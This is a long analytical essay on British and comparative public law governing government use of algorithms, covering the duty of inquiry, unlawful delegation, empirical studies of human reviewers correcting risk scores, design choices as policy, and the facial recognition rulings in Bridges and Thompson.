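The duty to inquire leaves public authorities mostly free to decide what to investigate, as the High Court explained in *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III. A claimant must show more than that another inquiry would have been sensible. The court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. This is the irrationality, or *Wednesbury*, standard that the court applied in *Johnson*.

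Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is enough for AI. Samiul Huq reports that Craig argues for a more demanding duty when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig also suggests closer review when AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests.

Samiul Huq thinks courts can require authorities to have information about the algorithms they use without creating a new standard. What an authority needs to know depends on the decision it is making, so if it relies heavily on an algorithm, information about the algorithm may be central to a rational decision. The Court of Appeal's ruling in *Balajigari* (2019) supports this argument, because it held that having the relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes another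 recent case, which suggests that the home secretary's duty of inquiry when deciding whether to detain migrants is sometimes more onerous than lawyers had thought.

Judges using either approach would probably agree about a department that had never tested its model. They could disagree about one that had tested it three years ago, on claimants unlike those it now serves. A judge applying the irrationality standard might consider the test poor but accept that a reasonable authority could rely on it, while a judge using Craig's more searching review could decide that the department should have tested the model again.

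Craig's approach would therefore protect more people, but judges would have to assess statistical evidence, which few are trained to do. They could limit this problem by reserving closer review for decisions that threaten someone's liberty or basic income. Samiul Huq's approach is easier for courts to adopt because it uses existing law, but he may overestimate how much courts can demand of officials under a test designed to leave choices to them.

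Neither approach helps a claimant who does not know that an algorithm was involved, as someone refused an advance may not.

### When an official surrenders the decision

Public law also forbids officials from giving away a power that parliament has given them. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* warns that a court might find that a public body delegated its power unlawfully if the court thinks a computer took the decision.

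An official who signs a decision may still have let someone else make it. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland under a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An official who refuses every request that a model flags would be open to the same criticism.

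Officials can still follow a policy, and often should, so that they treat similar people alike. The House of Lords accepted this in *British Oxygen* (1970), as long as the official is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A department can therefore use a score to guide its staff, but it should not forbid them to depart from it.

This rule could help the woman from the earlier example, who got 55 points for the new address and bank account she had after leaving a violent partner. If the statute lets an official consider her reason, the department cannot lawfully instruct its staff to ignore it. The rule would not help if the statute itself required officials to refuse anyone with 55 points, because they would then have no discretion. She would have to challenge that requirement, as the claimants did in *Johnson*.

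It may also be difficult to prove that an official has left the decision to the model. A written instruction to refuse every flagged claim would be strong evidence. But an official who always agrees with the model may sincerely believe that they considered each case, and may record a reason for every refusal. Following the ICO's advice to keep a record of how the person was involved would help, especially if the record includes cases where the official disagreed with the model.

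### Whether a decision needs a mental process

*Pintarich*, the Australian case about a computer-generated letter, shows what can happen when no official thinks about a case at all.

In 2014 the tax office sent Mr Pintarich a letter saying it would accept a lump sum of about $839,000 if he paid by a certain date. The letter said this figure included an estimate of the interest he owed. An officer had entered some details into a computer system, which generated the letter from a template. Pintarich paid on time. The tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

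Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The officer had never considered whether to cancel the remaining interest, so Pintarich could not hold the tax office to the letter that appeared to cancel it.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to develop as governments automated their work. People have to arrange their lives around official letters, and they cannot see what an official was thinking. In his view, it would undermine administrative law if an authority could send someone what looked like a decision and later disown it because of what its officer had been thinking.

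Under the majority's approach, Pintarich lost the benefit of a promise he had relied on. The same approach could protect other people from automation, since a refusal that nobody has thought about might have no legal force. But it could also make an automated refusal harder to challenge, because some Australian rights to go to court apply only if there is a "decision". The ruling depended on a particular letter and a particular tax power, so it does not settle the status of every automated result, and it does not bind British courts.

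Legislatures can state who is responsible for a decision made by a computer. Australian social security law treats a decision made by an authorised computer program as a decision of the head of the department. In Britain, a 1998 statute allows a computer to make many social security decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. These laws give the claimant a decision to appeal, but they do not require the responsible officer to look at the claimant's case.

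## How well people correct algorithms in practice

Laws that require a person to take part in the decision are based on the assumption that this person will notice when the algorithm is wrong. Researchers have tested similar assumptions since at least the 1990s, at first on people such as pilots and more recently on police officers, judges and social workers.

### Green's case against human oversight

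Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the broadest critique. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight and sorted them by what they require.

| What the policy demands | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant decision by a machine alone | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can comply by having someone approve results without checking them |
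| Officials keep their discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People often overrule an algorithm when it is right |
| Human involvement is "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Authority, explanations and instructions do not reliably improve decisions |

Green first claims that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. One reason is automation bias, which can lead officials to make errors of commission, such as refusing a claim flagged for a missing payslip when the payslip is in the file, and errors of omission, such as overlooking an obvious problem because the system raised no alert. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. When London police used live facial recognition, officers judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

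People also reject good advice. Green cites studies from several American states in which judges often overruled a tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same score.

He doubts that even "meaningful" involvement would help. The seven documents that call for it set out much the same expectations as the ICO's draft guidance, including that reviewers understand the system. But in some experiments, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong.

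Green also claims that requiring human oversight helps governments keep faulty systems and blame junior staff for the results. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face match, their chief blamed a poor investigation and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, officers would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches to avoid pursuing the wrong person.

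A court can make a similar mistake. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, and that it then has to be good enough to justify those changes.

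In these cases, officials and judges defended doubtful tools by pointing to human discretion, but the cases do not show that anyone would have dropped the tools without that defence. Green's first claim is easier to test.

### An online experiment with bail predictions

One of the clearest experiments behind that claim is Green's own. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each one was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The researchers chose only defendants whom courts had released, so they knew what had happened. They randomly assigned some participants to see a risk score as well.

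Participants who did not see the model's score wrongly rated 17.7% of the defendants who caused no trouble as likely to cause it. The rate was 14.8% for participants who saw the score and 10.1% for the model alone. The score therefore helped people, but they would have made fewer of these mistakes by copying it.

Green and Chen also measured how far the score pulled people's estimates towards it:

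influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

Suppose people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 42%. Seeing the score closes 12 points of the 20-point gap, so its influence is 0.6, close to the experiment's average of 0.61. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When the score was lower, its influence was almost the same for both groups.

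Participants who saw the score estimated a higher risk than the model did for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones. Race did not explain this difference once the researchers accounted for other facts, such as previous arrests. Participants were raising their estimates because of criminal records that the model had already counted, and Black defendants had longer records on average.

Nor could participants tell how accurate the model was. Those who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse.

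These results suggest that reviewers can't be assumed to correct a score. But the experiment gave people little chance to do better than the model. Apart from race and gender, the profiles contained only the five facts that the model had used. Half the participants finished within about 12 minutes, which leaves less than 30 seconds for each defendant. *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* argues that experiments of this kind are a weak guide to what judges do in court.

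Real judges may ignore an algorithm's score. Green and Chen report that after Kentucky required judges to consider one in 2011, the share of defendants released immediately without money bail rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. The tool had recommended such release for 90% of defendants.

### Following the advice one already believes

Some reviewers accept advice selectively. In two experiments, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether a person or an algorithm had made it. The researchers did not find this pattern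 when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

*‘Just like I thought’* describes related behaviour among Dutch police officers in an experiment with a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these could catch an algorithm's mistake when their instincts are sound, but they would be much less likely to catch one that confirms their prejudices.

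### Hotline staff who noticed wrong scores

Studies of professionals doing their ordinary work have been more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the children. If a child's risk of removal from home scores 18 or more, the system labels the investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

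The county later discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong data, such as zeros in place of a family's real history, so staff had seen some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done in 11,802 cases.

Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Their investigations found real problems that the displayed scores had understated. The agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the other investigated families.

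Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high, the mistake that matters most to people who are wrongly flagged. They investigated 57% of the cases that the system labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases it labelled mandatory. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear tendency to correct a score that was too high. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding the system, and a family with an inflated score could still have had a problem worth investigating.

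Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied whether staff made the tool's results fairer. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, they repeated their earlier work with corrected data from the county. They estimated that the tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

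This is good evidence that staff prevented the tool from widening the racial gap, but it does not show that staff and the tool together narrowed it much, since the gap was 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool.

The corrected data also reversed the comparison between the tool alone and staff using it. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate in the first analysis but 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They also doubt that accuracy is a fair way to compare the two, because the tool predicts later events, such as a child's removal from home, while staff are deciding whether a family needs a visit now.

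### A randomised trial in child protection

Staff in Allegheny County knew about the score in almost every case, so researchers could not compare them with similar staff working without it at the same time. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) made that comparison in another American child protection agency. They published revised results in February 2026.

The agency's workers met each weekday morning in teams of about five to decide which families to investigate. In the trial, which had a sample of 4,681, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen set of families. The score estimated the risk that the child would enter foster care. Workers did not have to consult the score or follow it, but they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions about these families.

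Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The teams achieved this by shifting investigations towards the children who were more likely to come to harm, rather than by investigating more families.

The workers also did not simply pick the families with the highest scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history, leaving more time to consider the new allegation and changes at home. The gains came mostly in complicated cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

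Workers with the score also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, a group that teams without the score investigated unusually often. Grimon and Mills are cautious about this result because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

The trial shows that a score can improve officials' decisions. It could not directly test whether officials also improve on the algorithm, because the agency could not lawfully let the algorithm decide alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how it would have performed. They conclude that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, in both safety and fairness. This evidence is weaker than the result on injuries, because it depends on statistical assumptions as well as random assignment.

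Even so, Green's first claim is now hard to accept as a general rule. The trial involved about 170 professionals making real decisions and measured harm with hospital records instead of the agency's own judgements. Earlier field evidence was more limited. Grimon and Mills note that a 2023 randomised trial of pretrial risk scores by Imai and colleagues evaluated only one judge.

A broader review gives Green more support. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own when the AI was better than people, but the combination brought gains when it was not.

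The two American examples fit this pattern. The bail model predicted better than the online participants, who made its predictions worse. But nobody has shown that Allegheny's tool predicts better than the county's staff.

A government should compare officials who use an algorithm with the algorithm alone if it wants to add human review to an automatic system, and with officials who have no score if it wants to give its officials one. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who saw the algorithm's score performed worse than the algorithm alone but better than people who had no score.

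### What successful reviewers had

No experiment has varied all the conditions of review separately, so the reasons why some reviewers succeed are partly guesswork. The best-supported reason is that they had information independent of the algorithm. Allegheny's staff had heard the phone call and could open the county's records, which still showed the family history missing from the faulty scores. The participants in the bail experiment had almost no information that the model lacked.

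A benefits official has a similar advantage if they contact the claimant, but not if they see only the data behind a flag. An officer who compares the same two photographs as a face-matching system can also add little without other evidence, and police inspectors found that some investigators had not looked for enough of it.

New information is most useful when the answer already exists. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, in which someone could in principle find out the truth, such as by checking a payslip to see what a person earned last May, from prediction, in which some uncertainty always remains, such as whether a defendant will come to court next month. Reviewers of benefit claims should therefore have a better chance of correcting mistakes than judges at a bail hearing. But researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, so officials may not correct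 the mistakes they could find.

Complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely more heavily on automated advice. The child protection teams had only minutes for each decision, but several people shared the work, so one could look up records while another took notes. A benefits official working alone might need much longer to learn as much about a case.

Reviewers also need to be able to use their authority without penalty. Workers in the child protection trial could ignore the score, while those in Allegheny County needed permission to reject the highest scores. Requiring permission can prevent careless decisions, but it pushes staff toward accepting high scores. If a benefits official has to justify clearing a flagged claimant but not refusing one, refusal is easier. Requiring reasons for both would remove that incentive but add paperwork.

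People improve more easily if they find out when they were wrong. The confident participants who predicted badly in Green and Chen's experiment show why reviewers' own impressions of their accuracy are not enough. If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claimant who then gives up, staff see no sign of the mistake. Robodebt showed that very few people ask for a review, so staff who wait for complaints will learn little. An office could instead thoroughly investigate a random sample of reviewed cases and tell reviewers the results.

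It could also tell them the system's precision. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on a system when they believe it is more accurate. A precision figure may therefore be more useful to a reviewer than an explanation of how the model works. Samiul Huq argues that public authorities have a duty to obtain this information, and the figure would give it to officials.

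### What review would do for 8,400 claimants

The hypothetical benefits office from earlier sections flagged 10,000 people at its low threshold, 8,400 of them wrongly. If reviewers catch 30% of those mistakes, they clear 2,520 people and leave 5,880 wrongly flagged.

The office could protect more people from false flags by moving to its high threshold, even without reviewers. That threshold wrongly flags only 1,100 people. To match that figure at the low threshold, reviewers would have to catch about 87% of the false flags. However, the high threshold also misses 700 more people who really were overpaid.

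The share of mistakes that reviewers catch can also be misleading, because someone who cleared 30% of all files at random would catch 30% of the false flags too. The office also needs to know how many correct flags its reviewers reject. Precision after review is

T × (1 − *m*) ÷ [T × (1 − *m*) + F × (1 − *c*)]

where T is the number of correct flags, F is the number of false ones, *c* is the share of false flags that reviewers clear, and *m* is the share of correct flags that they clear by mistake. The office has 1,600 correct flags and 8,400 false ones.

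| Reviewer | Honest people still flagged | Overpaid people cleared by mistake | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears 30% of files at random | 5,880 | 480 | 16% |
| Clears 30% of false flags and 5% of correct ones | 5,880 | 80 | 20.5% |
| Clears 80% of false flags and 5% of correct ones | 1,680 | 80 | 47.5% |

A reviewer who overrules the system at random leaves its precision unchanged. Yet someone who knew only that staff had overruled it in 3,000 cases might take this as proof of independent judgement. Some guidance encourages that mistake by treating frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of real human oversight.

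Even after the skilled reviewer removes four-fifths of the false flags, more than half of the remaining flags are wrong, because the model's precision was so low to begin with. An official who treated a case that passed review as a proven overpayment would usually be mistaken.

Catching 80% would also take more staff. Suppose each employee works 1,650 hours a year. If reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of the 10,000 files, the office needs about two reviewers. If they spend two hours on each, so that they can contact claimants and check other records, it needs about 12. At the high threshold, the office has only 2,000 files, and fewer than three reviewers could spend two hours on each. An office with a fixed budget should therefore choose its threshold and its method of review together, since every extra flagged file leaves less time for the others.

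### Whether better design is the answer

Defenders of human oversight can accept that much existing review is poor and still want to improve it. A hospital that found its staff were misreading scans would train them, give them more time or change the equipment before deciding that nobody should look at the scans. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this view, and want designers to help people find and correct software faults and wrong predictions because these will always occur.

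In experiments, asking people to make a provisional decision before they see an algorithm's suggestion has sometimes improved the final result, because it forces them to think about the case first. DWP goes further by not showing officials the flags from its advances model at all.

This arrangement could also help DWP assess how well its review works, because DWP can compare how often officials refuse flagged requests with how often they refuse the control group requests mixed in with them. DWP would still need an independent check on whether the refusals were right.

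Green accepts that better design could bring some improvement and wants researchers to study it, but he gives three reasons to doubt that it will be enough.

Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. This is a strong objection to human review when the reviewer and the model have the same facts, as they did in the bail experiment. It is much weaker when the reviewer can obtain a fact the model never had, such as the income on a payslip, because an official can use that fact without being better at statistics than the model.

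He also thinks the policies have conflicting aims, because they call for both the consistency of a machine and the flexibility of a person. Officials faced this conflict before they had algorithms, whenever they had to apply a general policy to an unusual case. A department can reduce it by specifying which factors outside the model an official may consider.

The last reason is that even perfect review would make an unjust system look respectable. If the state should not be scanning faces in a crowd, a skilled officer who rejects every false match doesn't make the practice right. This is a good argument against treating review as enough to justify any system, but it is no reason to leave reviewers out of systems that are acceptable.

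Green would require an agency to show, before using a system, that its proposed form of review works, and then to obtain public approval. The first requirement fits the evidence well. Review has succeeded in some settings and failed in others, so an agency cannot rely on another agency's results, let alone on the mere presence of an official.

### The "humanwashing" critique

Companies and governments often describe an official's role by saying there is a "human in the loop". Wilson and colleagues call careless use of this phrase "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is.

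The phrase "human in the loop" comes from engineering. In a control loop, sensors send information to an operator, who sends back instructions that change how the machine behaves. An official who reads a risk score is usually not in such a loop, because the official makes a decision but need not send anything back to the system that produced the score. Wilson and colleagues think the metaphor suggests control that the person may not have and hides important details, such as what reviewers can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any effect.

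They also point to a legal incentive to claim human involvement. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have excluded systems in which a person played a role, so a company could have gained by saying that its system was one of these. The EU withdrew the proposal in 2025, but public bodies have a similar incentive under British data protection rules, whose safeguards apply only to decisions without meaningful human involvement.

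Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect a human reviewer is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of it. In Britain, the Home Office defends police face searches by pointing to human checks, and DWP defends its advances model the same way. Neither has published the share of false matches or false flags that its staff catch, so the public cannot tell how well the reviewers correct errors.

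The child protection trial provides some empirical evidence of improvement from human involvement, so the critique goes too far when it repeats Green's 2022 view that there is none. The missing figures matter more than the dispute over the word "loop", because the choice of metaphor would matter little if a department published reliable figures.

A reviewer's success rate also doesn't measure whether the person under review can understand, question and reshape the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that this is the central question, and not only whether the official exercises sound judgement. In the child protection trial, families the teams chose not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. The teams made better decisions without hearing from these families, and there are good reasons not to alarm a parent over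 an unfounded report.

A benefits office has less excuse for not consulting claimants before a decision, because consulting them gives the reviewer independent information and the claimant a hearing.

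## Legal and public control over a system's design

An official who hears from a wrongly flagged claimant can clear that person, but the model will keep flagging others for the same reason. To prevent those errors, someone has to change the model's target, training data or threshold. Green and several legal scholars argue that these design choices are public policy, so the law should control them as it controls other policies.

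### How a design choice becomes policy

In an invented example, a statute requires a benefits office to look for overpayments, and the office can carry out 1,000 investigations a year. The developers of the model that selects cases have to decide what it should find. If they train it to find overpayments of any size, the investigations lead to 300 recoveries averaging £100, mostly from people whose wages change from month to month. If they train it to find the largest sums, the investigations lead to 60 recoveries averaging £1,500, mostly from people with undeclared savings.

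With the second model, the office recovers £90,000 instead of £30,000, but it also investigates 940 honest people instead of 700. The statute doesn't specify which result is better. If a minister announced that investigators would concentrate on low-paid workers with irregular hours, members of parliament could question the decision. A developer who picks the first target has much the same effect on those workers, and may not realise that there was a choice to debate.

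### Legal duties that a design can breach

Yeung and Harkens (2023) argue in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* that British law already limits these design choices. They examine four steps in building criminal justice tools: choosing data, training the model, testing it, and designing the screen on which officials see the results.

The choice of data can lead an official to answer the wrong legal question. Suppose the law requires an official to decide whether a suspect is likely to commit a crime if released. No complete record of crimes exists, so developers often train models on arrests. If two suspects each have a 20% chance of committing a crime, but police arrest half of the offenders in one suspect's neighbourhood and a tenth in the other's, the suspects' chances of arrest are 10% and 2%. A model that predicted arrests perfectly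 would rate one suspect as five times the risk of the other, although they are equally likely to offend.

Public bodies must base their decisions on relevant considerations. Yeung and Harkens therefore argue that police could not lawfully hold someone in custody solely because a model predicted another arrest. They say developers should at least call such a model a predictor of arrests, so that officials know what the score means.

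Using the data at all may also be unlawful. After riots in 2011, London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Matrix, a database that gave suspected gang members a red, amber or green "harm score". It also listed victims of gang crime, and people with no convictions. In 2018 the data protection regulator found that the police had broken data protection law, partly because they had not clearly separated victims from suspects. The regulator also found that the police had failed to comply with the equality duty, since the database disproportionately listed Black men.

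Yeung and Harkens argue that thresholds must respect the presumption of innocence, and they criticise the designers of Durham's HART tool for treating the failure to identify a dangerous suspect as a worse mistake than wrongly labelling someone dangerous. Their argument is strong for decisions to lock someone up before trial but weaker for HART, which helped officers decide whether to offer suspects a way to avoid prosecution. A suspect who wasn't offered this could still make the prosecution prove its case.

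Even the design of the screen can cause a legal breach, because an officer who sees only the words "high risk" may be unable to give the suspect reasons for a decision. Yeung and Harkens want the screen to show what the score means and remind the officer that the suspect can ask for reasons and contest the result.

They conclude that a public body should not use a tool unless it can show that the tool complies with these duties. Lawyers would work with the developers from the start, and a public register would record the threshold, who chose it and how. DWP's published record on the Universal Credit advances model contains none of that information about its threshold.

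This analysis shows that a technical choice can be unlawful, but many important choices are between lawful options. Both models in the benefits example might satisfy every duty that Yeung and Harkens describe. Somebody would still have to choose between them, and the law does little to settle who that should be when a government buys its software from a company.

### Policies that arrive with the software

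An American federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain its final choice. The statute that requires this exempts matters relating to contracts and to an agency's own management. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that agencies can therefore change how they treat people by buying a system, without the public scrutiny that a written rule would receive.

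The safeguards in procurement law mainly protect fair competition and value for money. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge the contract, and a claimant who objects to the software's threshold has no such right.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, the risk tool that a Wisconsin court used in sentencing Eric Loomis. The state said that COMPAS compared each offender with a group of the same gender. Suppose a man and a woman give identical answers and each score 60 points. If that score is higher than those of half the men in his comparison group and 80% of the women in hers, the man would be rated in the middle of the scale and the woman near the top. If the software compared them both with everyone, they would receive the same rating.

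Wisconsin forbids judges to use gender as a factor in sentencing, so how COMPAS accounted for gender mattered legally. Yet the federal government's lawyer told the US Supreme Court that this was unclear, and gave that as a reason not to hear Loomis's appeal. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that state officials had ever discussed the question. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a serious argument for using gender, that men and women reoffend at different rates, but by then courts had already used the scores to sentence people.

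Other agencies know little about what they have bought. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records on six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction supplied the algorithm and details of its development. Most had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how to tell whether it had succeeded. Their staff may have discussed these questions, but a court cannot review their reasons without a record of them.

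Mulligan and Bamberger would require a reasoned public process for design choices that limit an agency's future discretion or involve a choice between values, but not public consultation for every purchase. The process would cover the benefits model's target but not, for example, the choice of programming language. They also want "contestable design", meaning software that shows staff the value judgements built into it and lets them question those judgements. A system that keeps learning can change its own policy after launch, so the agency would have to keep reviewing it.

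### How Arkansas cut people's care at home

A case from Arkansas shows what can happen when a state skips the public process. Arkansas pays carers to help people with disabilities and low incomes wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set their weekly hours of care. The state's Department of Human Services then introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups with fixed hours based on their answers to the nurses' questions, and the nurses could not change the result.

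Some people gained hours of care, and others lost many. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The litigation also exposed a coding error that had mostly lowered the hours of people with cerebral palsy.

Arkansas law requires agencies to give public notice of a new rule and consider comments on it. The state's Department of Human Services published a notice about changes to its care programme without disclosing that an algorithm would replace nurses' judgement. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the use of the algorithm. The following year, a trial judge struck down the rule because the department had not given proper notice.

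Neither court decided that 32 hours was too few for someone like Dobbs, and the department could have adopted the same algorithm again after giving proper notice. Still, consultation would have given doctors, carers and disabled people a chance to object before anyone lost help. They might not have found the coding error from a general description, but they could have asked the department to run the software on real cases and explain the largest cuts.

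A British claimant could not usually win on the same ground, because Britain has no general law that makes public bodies consult before they adopt a rule. The two main English rulings on live facial recognition were therefore based on human rights and equality law.

### Watchlists and locations in South Wales

South Wales Police tested live facial recognition in Cardiff, comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was twice near the cameras. Article 8, the right to private life at issue in the SyRI case, requires any interference to be "in accordance with the law". The rules must therefore be public, and clear enough to stop officers acting arbitrarily.

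In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category covered people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could have included almost anyone. The judges did not find that scanning faces was always unlawful, or that the two uses Bridges complained about were disproportionate.

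The force had also breached its equality duty by not checking the software properly for bias. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details of its training data. The court thought this understandable, but held that the force could not pass its duty to a supplier. A British public body that buys a system is therefore still responsible for finding out whether it discriminates, which partly answers the concern about procurement.

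### The challenge to London's revised policy

In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist and whom police suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, record that officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes, according to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group.

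Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. That September, the Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy that no longer let officers add people to watchlists merely because they were victims or associates of someone on a list. Big Brother Watch credits the legal action for the change. But Holgate and Farbey note that the police had decided in March, two months before the claim, to review the policy, so the lawsuit was probably not the only cause.

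The claimants then challenged the new policy, and lost in April 2026. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that police may use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be. The policy also limits who can go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each use and consider whether it is proportionate. The judges held that these rules together prevented arbitrary decisions and fixed the faults found in *Bridges*.

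The rule on crime hotspots shows how much policymaking can go into setting a threshold. William Page, a law lecturer writing for Inforrm, explains that the police divide London into hexagons and compare their crime rates over three years. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if it is in the top 25% for its local police area. In an area with 400 hexagons, 100 would qualify, even if crime halved everywhere. A hexagon with 30 crimes could be a hotspot in a quiet part of London, while one with 60 in a busier part might not be.

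This rule is clear, and the case was mainly about clarity rather than whether a quarter is the right share. Holgate and Farbey stressed that the court's role was not to make policy decisions for the police, and they refused to admit expert evidence on how much of London the policy covered. They also accepted that officers could use "operational experience" to identify hotspots, because they read the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge of crime rather than one officer's hunch.

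### Questions the London ruling left open

The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty, so the court did not decide whether London needs so many scans or whether the police had done enough to check the software for bias. The judges also declined to consider how the policy would apply to permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon. They accepted that police might have used the same watchlist at two places, but thought this concerned how officers applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful.

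The police can rely on the ruling as approval of how their policy limits discretion, but not as a finding that the system is accurate or fair. Those questions matter because the Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, according to Big Brother Watch. After the ruling, Thompson said he intended to appeal, which would require a court's permission. The policy remains in force unless a higher court overturns the ruling.

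Parliament may settle some of these questions first. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published in November, the government said it would introduce a statute giving the police and other public bodies specific powers and duties. The statute would also create an independent body to take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs. This body could monitor compliance and enforce standards.

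Yeung and Harkens have long wanted a statute of this kind. They criticise the High Court's reasoning in the first round of *Bridges*, which compared live facial recognition to an officer taking a photograph. An officer with an ordinary camera cannot check thousands of strangers against a list in an afternoon, so they think parliament should debate and expressly authorise live facial recognition. In Thompson's case, the judges did not accept that the technology had become materially more intrusive since *Bridges*, but parliament is free to disagree.

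A statute could also give the police wide powers with few real limits. The government says it wants the law both to help police adopt new technology and to protect people's rights. Big Brother Watch is alarmed that ministers plan a fivefold increase in facial recognition. Much will depend on whether the new body can see test results early and stop a system that fails.

### Approval before use

Green proposes institutional oversight instead of relying on human reviewers. An agency would have to justify a high-stakes system and get it approved before using it.

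Under Green's proposal, an agency would first write a report. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software was, including, in Green's view, police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how much it can trust the algorithm. The algorithm would have to pass rigorous tests, and its source code, training data and development would have to be open to scrutiny.

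| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly automated | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Green suggests gathering the required evidence that human review works through quick experiments with members of the public, followed by tests with the officials who would use the system. After launch, the agency would keep checking how staff responded to the algorithm, including whether they overruled it more often for one racial group than for another.

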